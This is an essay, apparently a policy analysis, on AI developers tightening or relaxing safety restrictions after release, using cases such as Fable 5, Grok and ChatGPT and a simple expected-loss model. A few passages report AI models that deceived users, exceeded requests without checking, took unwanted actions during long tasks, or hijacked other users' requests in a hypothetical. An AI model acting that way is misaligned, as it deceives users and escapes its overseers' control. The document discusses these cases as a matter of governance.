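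The reversal was mostly the correction of a mistake, though it weakened security somewhat. It doesn't settle whether the limits were justified. Anthropic argued that the limits kept it from helping the developers most willing to break its terms, but they also hindered its competitors. Part of the anger was about secrecy, as in the dispute over OpenAI's rerouting of emotional messages. Anthropic's quick disclosure removed one of the main objections to the restriction and let the company keep it.

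### Grok's image editing

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, let users of the social network X post a photograph of a real person and ask for a version in a bikini or underwear. The Paris organisation AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 Grok images. More than half showed people in "minimal attire", most of them women, and about 2% appeared to be minors, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026).

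On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers, which made abusers easier to identify but left them able to continue. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia the day after. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, then opened an investigation, and California's attorney general announced another on 14 January. The same day, X said Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers. It also blocked users from creating such images where they are illegal.

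The company behind Grok had advertised a "Spicy Mode", but it announced a broad restriction four days after the first national ban, despite users' attachment to the feature. The people in the photographs, who often weren't Grok users, had the strongest complaint, and governments acted for them. In most disputes about AI restrictions, the people who benefit from a restriction are strangers who never find out that it helped them.

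The restriction proved hard to enforce. On 15 January The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that Grok was still undressing people. *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), an article on the French technology site Clubic, reports that a Wired investigation in June found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website. The January announcement had mainly concerned Grok on X, and some of the images may have been older than the restriction, but five months was long enough to find and remove them.

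It is unclear whether xAI could not enforce the limits or did not try very hard. It had a financial reason to try, because SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing.

### ChatGPT's limits on weapons information

OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's safety restrictions on 30 October 2026, almost four years after launching it. ChatGPT would no longer give teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems that somebody could misuse, even if the question looked harmless and nothing suggested violent intent. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT would also give all users, including adults, less detail about past mass attacks and would not reconstruct them, even if the details were elsewhere online.

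These rules also have a safety margin, because OpenAI chose to refuse many questions it knew were innocent. The limits apply whatever the user's reason, so a historian who studies a particular attack cannot get the withheld detail by explaining why she needs it. Adults whom OpenAI's age prediction mistakes for teenagers face the stricter rules until they prove their age. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no figure for how often that happens.

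No regulator is known to have ordered the change, but OpenAI faced a string of lawsuits over young people who were harmed or died, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). Three weeks before the announcement, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* had rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The institute, which gets some of its funding from AI companies, had tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI introduced its teenage version in August. It is unclear whether the rating influenced OpenAI.

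The same tests raise doubts about how many teenagers the new limits will reach. Accounts registered to adults never moved into the teenage version, even after testers told the chatbot they were 13. OpenAI has since said it strengthened its age prediction, so this result may be out of date.

It is too early to know whether the limits will last. OpenAI said they would start to take effect over the following few weeks, and the first news reports appeared before most users could have noticed any difference. The teenage limits will probably be easier to keep than a similar rule for adults, for the same reasons that apply to Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors. The limits on past attacks affect more people and are more likely to draw complaints.

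### Restricting Kimi through its training data

Moonshot AI could not change the Kimi models people had already downloaded, so it restricted the next version. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

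The restricted model was therefore much better at hacking than the unrestricted one it replaced, and more dangerous to the public. Users lost nothing they had before, and someone who wanted help with an attack had little reason to go back to an older version. Moonshot withheld part of an improvement, which is easier than taking away something people already use.

A restriction of this kind is present in every copy of the model, which is an advantage over a filter on the company's own computers. But Moonshot published the weights in November, so someone who has the missing material could still train a copy on it.

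### Whether the strict start helped

| Change | Who pressed for it | Who lost access | Reaction | Whether it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 suspended, June 2026 | US government | Everyone | Anthropic complied but objected | Until 1 July |
| Fable 5's stricter cybersecurity filter, July 2026 | US government | Programmers whose harmless requests it caught | Some criticism | Still strict in the autumn |
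| Fable 5's biology filter loosened, August 2026 | Users, and Anthropic's own plan | Nobody | Users had asked for it | In force in the autumn |
| Fable 5's hidden limits made visible, June 2026 | AI researchers and developers | Nobody new | Anger at the secrecy, then an apology | Visible limits still in force in the autumn |
| Grok's image editing, January 2026 | Governments and regulators | People who edited pictures of others | Regulators kept investigating | Announced for all users, but poorly enforced |
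| ChatGPT's weapons limits, October 2026 | Lawsuits and public scrutiny | Teenagers, and everyone for past attacks | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, October 2026 | Moonshot itself, as far as is known | Nobody, compared with the previous version | Unknown | Permanent in the published version, though users can retrain copies |

Fable 5's strict start probably made later changes easier. Anthropic's largest voluntary change could be to loosen restrictions, and when the company had to tighten the cybersecurity filter, the classifiers, notices and fallbacks were already running. A business that had set up fallbacks in June could keep the same code in July, though more of its requests would go to the weaker model. xAI, by contrast, had to introduce controls during a scandal, and they reportedly did not work the next day.

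Part of this advantage comes from having a filtering system in place, even a permissive one. A company could launch with a classifier that blocks very little and tighten it later. Its engineers would be as well prepared as Anthropic's were, but its users would still lose answers they had been getting.

Anthropic started strict and still drew loud complaints, perhaps because people expected a new model to be better at everything than the last one. No user protest in the permissive cases is known to have forced a reversal as quickly as the protest over the hidden limits did.

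The cases also differ in too many ways to show what effect the launch policy had. Anthropic restricted help with weapons and hacking, xAI restricted sexual images, and ChatGPT's new rules mostly affect teenagers. Governments backed the tightening of both Fable 5 and Grok, so those restrictions might have taken effect whatever users thought. Fable 5's users had only three days to build anything before the suspension, while some of ChatGPT's users have had years.

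How a company launches a product also reflects what the company is like. A company that tolerates complaints for the sake of caution in June will probably still do so in July. One that advertises a Spicy Mode may be slow to enforce limits on it. Anthropic might have handled a late tightening better than xAI even if it had launched Fable 5 without filters.

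## What the evidence implies for how AI systems are released

A developer that may need restrictions can impose them at launch, add them when a danger appears, or withhold the model from most people until the risks are better understood. Restricting late is often harder than restricting early, but early restrictions block good uses and may prove unnecessary.

### Four release strategies

OpenAI has long favoured iterative deployment, which means releasing gradually stronger systems and using the experience to make the next ones safer. Its reasons, quoted in the commentary *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, are that steady releases give people time to adapt to AI and to report its benefits and risks, and that real use shows researchers which threats to work on next. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate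 everything a model will do.

OpenAI supports this with an internal case. It let staff use a model built to work alone for long periods, saw the model take unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed, and paused access. It turned those failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over longer tasks, and built a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

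The case is good evidence that use reveals faults that tests miss, but it is not an example of a permissive launch. No outside customer had built anything on the model, so OpenAI could pause it with little disruption. OpenAI also made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious and has been reducing unnecessary interruptions since.

That is close to the strategy of starting strict and relaxing later, which Anthropic used for Fable 5's biology filter. OpenAI endorses the same strategy in *Our principles*, which commits the company to caution under uncertainty and to "relaxing constraints with more evidence". The main argument for starting strict is that most users get the model immediately while the developer improves the filter for the rest.

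Other researchers have proposed widening access in stages. Irene Solaiman led a 2019 report on OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI published the smallest version in February and the largest in November, which left time to look for misuse. Solaiman later described release as a gradient from fully closed to fully open. Toby Shevlane argued for "structured access", in which the developer keeps the model on its own computers and offers it through an interface that limits what people can do with it. Stages help because few people depend on the model when the developer is most likely to discover a problem. OpenAI had only part of this advantage with GPT-2, because it could have withheld the next version but could not take back the weights it had already published.

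A developer can also hold a model back entirely. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what people asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). A filter that blocks certain subjects would not have fixed this, since the model could deceive people about any subject.

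Holding the model back took away nothing customers already had, and the delay was short because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A long delay would have been harder to justify, because holding back a model denies it to everyone, including the great majority whose use is harmless. It also doesn't remove the danger inside the company, where staff may keep using the model.

### When a strict start is worth its cost

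Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer suspects a model may be dangerous in some subject and can launch it with or without a filter. Before the developer learns whether the danger is real, the filter would block good uses worth *C* = 6. Without the filter, a real danger would do harm *H* = 20 before the developer noticed it. Adding the filter at that point would cause *T* = 10 more in losses than having had it from the start. After that, losses are the same for both launches and cancel out.

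A strict launch causes a loss of 6 (*C*) whether or not the danger is real. A permissive launch causes a loss of 30 (*H* + *T*) if the danger is real and no loss if it is not. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, the strict launch has the lower expected loss when *p*(*H* + *T*) is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* is above 6/30, or 0.20.

A developer that ignores *T* would compare 20*p* with 6 and launch permissively whenever *p* is below 0.30. If *p* is 0.25, it would expect to lose 5 instead of 6 by doing so, but the true expected loss is 7.5. The difficulty of tightening later therefore changes the decision only for dangers of intermediate probability, between 0.20 and 0.30 in this example.

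Lock-in also matters less for the worst dangers. If *H* were 2,000, the threshold would be about 0.003 with or without *T*, so a developer that fears a catastrophe can justify caution without considering lock-in.

No case so far gives a figure for *T*, and it probably varies widely. For a narrow filter with a good fallback, it might be 2 instead of 10, which would put the threshold at 0.27. For a companion chatbot that people have used for a year, it could be much larger.

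The calculation also assumes that the developer tightens restrictions once it finds the danger. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that it gives in to protest instead, which avoids *T* but allows further harm of 50. The expected loss from a real danger is then 38 (20 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50), and the threshold falls to about 0.16. I think this is the more serious reason to worry about late tightening, because the loss from angering customers is bounded, while the harm from never adding the restriction may not be.

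A less careful rival raises the threshold. If a strict launch drives some of the dangerous use to a rival with no filter, that use still does harm. Let *d* be the share that moves and *R* the harm the rival's model would do if all of it moved. The expected loss from a strict launch is then *C* + *pdR*, and the strict launch is better when *p* is above *C*/(*H* + *T* − *dR*).

| Share of dangerous use that moves | Threshold if the rival notices the danger as quickly (*R* = 20) | Threshold if the rival takes longer (*R* = 30) |
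|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A quarter | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Half | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| All | 0.60 | Strict launch never better |

Companies often use this argument against restricting themselves, and it has some merit. But people with good uses can switch to the rival too. If the rival serves half of the blocked good uses equally well, the loss to society falls from 6 to 3, and the thresholds in the "half" row drop to 0.15 and 0.20. The company still counts those customers as lost, so it will see a stronger case for permissiveness than society should.

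The share of misusers who switch to another model also depends on the kind of misuse. A determined attacker will look for another model, but someone who misuses a tool because it is readily available may not. Many of the people who used Grok to undress strangers in images were probably in the second group.

### Preparing to tighten

Even a developer that starts strict will sometimes find that it was not strict enough. O'Brien, Ee and Williams wrote a 2023 framework for this situation, with five types of deployment correction that range from blocking individual accounts to destroying the model. Between these extremes, a developer can cap the number of applications that outsiders build on a model, shorten the text it can process, stop customers from retraining it, cut off its access to other software, or ban it from high-stakes work. O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining these, for example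 by letting only outside auditors retrain a model. They also suggest acting on weak evidence when the correction is mild, such as a filter, and requiring stronger evidence for a shutdown.

Companies will probably still hesitate to withdraw a model. A company that does so may lose reputation and revenue, and customers may sue if their contracts did not reserve the company's right to withdraw it. Meanwhile, rivals that take fewer precautions gain. If open models will soon have the same capability, the company may also doubt that withdrawing its own would achieve much.

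They also worry that, before launch, competition may tempt companies to play down risks and release early, relying on later corrections to fix whatever goes wrong. A good plan for tightening could then make permissive launches more common. The plan lowers *T* in the calculation, but a company that overestimates the reduction will launch permissively when it should not.

Most of the framework's practical advice is about reducing the damage to customers, so that the company hesitates less:

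- Customers whose work is critical to safety should agree on a fallback in advance, which could be an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. The contract should require it.
- The developer should sort customers into tiers and contact the critical ones first. A maker of mental health apps needs a call, while an individual subscriber can read an email.
- Compensation can follow the same tiers, with credits for individuals and money for businesses that lose income.
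- Contracts that promise a minimum level of service should make an exception for dangerous models, so that the developer is not under pressure to restore one too soon.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that some customers will build poor fallbacks or none. Kim found that most programmers replaced retired models only after the shutdown date, which suggests that poor or missing fallbacks will be common. A contract can settle who pays if a hospital's backup fails, but it can't prevent the failure. Some substitutes also fail for technical reasons. If the developer shortens the text a model can process, a program that sends long documents will break even if the developer announces the change.

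Under the framework, companies should also decide beforehand who may shut a model down. In one hypothetical scenario, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at night while the chief executive is asleep, and the leader of the security team shuts it down without asking first. This allows a faster response, and staff who are not responsible for revenue have less reason to wait and see whether customers will complain.

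### What companies have adopted

Ee and colleagues examined the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023 and found gaps in monitoring after release and in responding to incidents. Companies have since filled some of them, at least on paper. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists testing after deployment and conditions for halting development among the things that company policies cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets EU and Californian rules, includes procedures for responding to incidents, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

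According to Blockport, the framework defines a systemic risk as a foreseeable single incident that kills more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The harms in the lawsuits over GPT-4o would probably not qualify, because they were spread over many separate conversations. A company with a thorough plan for catastrophes can therefore still have to improvise when a popular product harms people one at a time.

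Fallbacks are the part of O'Brien and colleagues' 2023 advice that users are most likely to have encountered. Anthropic built them into Fable 5, and not charging for cybersecurity blocks is a small form of compensation. OpenAI's monitor for long-running models resembles the automatic triggers recommended in the same advice, but a user can override it after a false alarm.

This kind of preparation takes time and substantial computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

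It is harder to tell whether companies have adopted the contract exceptions, because most contracts with large customers are private. Published plans are weak evidence of what a company would do under pressure. For example, OpenAI promised "plenty of notice" before removing GPT-4o again, then gave 15 days.

### Which practical measures help

Trusted access seems to me the most useful measure, because it helps the people whom a restriction harms most. Anthropic now runs a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals in the field access to several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. If such a programme restored half of the good uses that a strict launch blocks, *C* would fall from 6 to 3 and the threshold from 0.20 to 0.10. It would also reduce *T* for a late restriction, since a virologist who already has verified access would lose little when the public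 filter tightens. This requires the programme to exist before the restriction. Fable 5's programme did not, and in August Anthropic could only promise biologists future access.

Vetting has its own drawbacks. A university laboratory can pass it more easily than an independent researcher or a student, and a company may be tempted to approve its best customers first, as the US government alleged that Facebook did. Attackers can also steal an approved account. For this reason, a company in another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues decides against keeping approved customers online during an attack.

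Fable 5's hidden limits and ChatGPT's silent rerouting caused distrust that visible blocks would avoid. Visible blocks do help attackers map the filter, so a developer may need a wider safety margin to compensate, but for most subjects that tradeoff seems worthwhile.

Advance notice works well for changes that are not urgent. In Kim's data, longer notice went with earlier repairs, and planned outages can reach customers who ignore announcements. But a grace period can prolong the harm, as Facebook's did, so the length of notice should depend on how much harm the old behaviour can do in the meantime. When the danger is serious, developers should apply the filter first and make any exceptions for vetted customers afterwards.

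Some developers let API customers choose a dated model version that does not change, so that an update cannot alter how their programs behave without warning. Customers can then test the next version before moving to it. But developers should not freeze the safeguards too, because customers misusing the model would then stay on an old version to avoid new filters. Developers can tighten a classifier without changing the model, and they should tell customers from the start that they may do so.

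Keeping existing users on old terms, as Replika's owner did, has the same weakness to a greater degree. It is a reasonable way to change a price, but for a safety restriction I can see a case for it only when the restriction is meant to stop new users from forming a habit and sudden withdrawal would hurt existing users. Even then, the exemption should eventually end.

In theory, expiry dates make permissions easier to withdraw, because people resent losing something less if they knew it was temporary. Their record is poor, though mostly because companies kept extending them, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and the Claude Code bonus. A date would be more credible if access ended automatically unless the developer published a safety test that justified renewing it. Staff would then have to argue for keeping a permission rather than for removing it. No AI company is known to have tried this with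 a safety restriction.

### Tightening together

Most of these measures make a restriction easier for users to accept. Joint action would also reduce *d* in the threshold calculation, because users would have no permissive rival to switch to. It would also remove one justification for loosening restrictions. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it might adjust its own safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, after confirming that the risks had changed and acknowledging the adjustment publicly. The company has been rewriting that policy, so the clause may no longer apply, but it shows how one developer's careless release can lead others to loosen their restrictions.

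OpenAI has since called for shared rules. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed in November 2026, proposes a starting point for common safety standards. In a separate statement of its policy plans, OpenAI committed to building voluntary standards with other developers "with or without government support". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* goes further by combining collective action among the companies with government measures to change their incentives and monitor them.

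Competition law is an obstacle to some of this. An agreement among competitors to offer customers less can be illegal even if their motives are good, because customers normally rely on rivalry to get better products. The Associated Press (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, reported that chatbot subscribers had sued all four in September, alleging that the companies' leaders had made such an agreement through their public support for slowing AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

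The objection has substance because companies that are allowed to agree on which capabilities to withhold could also withhold ones that are merely expensive to provide, or that help customers build competing products. Fable 5's limits on distillation and AI research show how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether a restriction is meant to improve safety or protect the business. Altman and Brockman credit competition with giving people choice and preventing a concentration of power.

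Some kinds of cooperation carry less of this risk. Companies can share reports of attacks, or agree on a scale for how serious a bypass is, while each decides separately what to block. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest borrowing an arrangement from shipping, in which owners pool money to cover one another's large losses. A similar pool could compensate an AI company that has to withdraw a model. This would lower the cost of tightening restrictions without requiring companies to agree on when to tighten them, although the pool would need rules against members who take risks at the others' expense. These measures would not bind developers that don't take part, and they could not recall open weights.

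### What governments can order

A legal requirement avoids most of the antitrust problem, because the companies are obeying a rule rather than making a deal with each other. If the rule covers every provider, it also removes permissive rivals, at least within one country. Users also have less reason to think that protest will work, and in Laurin and colleagues' experiments this made people more accepting of a restriction.

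Governments have so far used a patchwork of powers. The US order against Fable 5 was aimed at foreign nationals, Italy acted against Replika under privacy law, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. Each measure was quick, but none let the government choose the narrowest restriction that would deal with the danger.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a power designed for tightening restrictions after release. Its Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Reporting can reveal a danger sooner, but the company still decides whether to tighten its restrictions.

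AI companies are already familiar with the idea of a recall. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2023 US Senate hearing at which Amodei, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Senator Richard Blumenthal discussed the need for ways to recall dangerous models. Letting a regulator require a repaired filter by a set date, and withdrawal only if that fails, would address much of Anthropic's objection to the order against Fable 5 and disrupt users less.

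### The objection that strict launches harm people and hide what they need

Safety restrictions harm legitimate users, some more than others. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed after isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that blocks questions about toxins could get in the way of the next such drug, and the patients it would have helped would never know. Strictness therefore does harm even if the danger turns out to be imaginary. The calculation sets this harm at 6 whether or not the danger is real, and if *C* were 12 the threshold would be 0.40.

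The second half of the objection is that developers learn less from a strict launch. If a model refuses nearly all questions about biology, its developer cannot see what biologists would have done with the answers, and the developer may keep blocking harmless work. Suppose the lessons from a permissive launch are worth 3. The loss from a strict launch then rises from 6 to 9, and the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.30, which cancels the effect of *T*.

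A developer can still learn a good deal from a strict launch, however. It sees the requests it blocks, and it can run a looser filter in the background to count how many of them that filter would have allowed. It cannot see whether people would have used the answers well, or which questions they stopped asking after the first refusal. To learn that, it needs to give some users fuller access, and a vetted group can supply much of the evidence before many people depend on the permission. OpenAI learned about its long-running model from limited use by its own staff. A small group will miss rare kinds of misuse and unexpected uses, so some of these will appear only when access widens.

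Strict filters may also last longer than they should. People who have never had a capability rarely campaign for it, and a company that fears blame has little reason to relax a filter that few customers complain about. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter within two months, but many users were asking for that change. A developer that starts strict could publish how many harmless requests it blocks and set a date for reviewing each restriction, so that the people it shuts out can hold it accountable.

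The case for starting with strict restrictions is therefore strongest where the possible harm is large or irreversible and the developer can give access to professionals who need the blocked uses. It is weak for things like a chatbot's tone or the length of its answers, where mistakes do little damage and ordinary use is the best way to find them. Developers can't always tell in advance which behaviors are low-risk. For example, GPT-4o's flattery looked like a matter of tone until some users came to harm.
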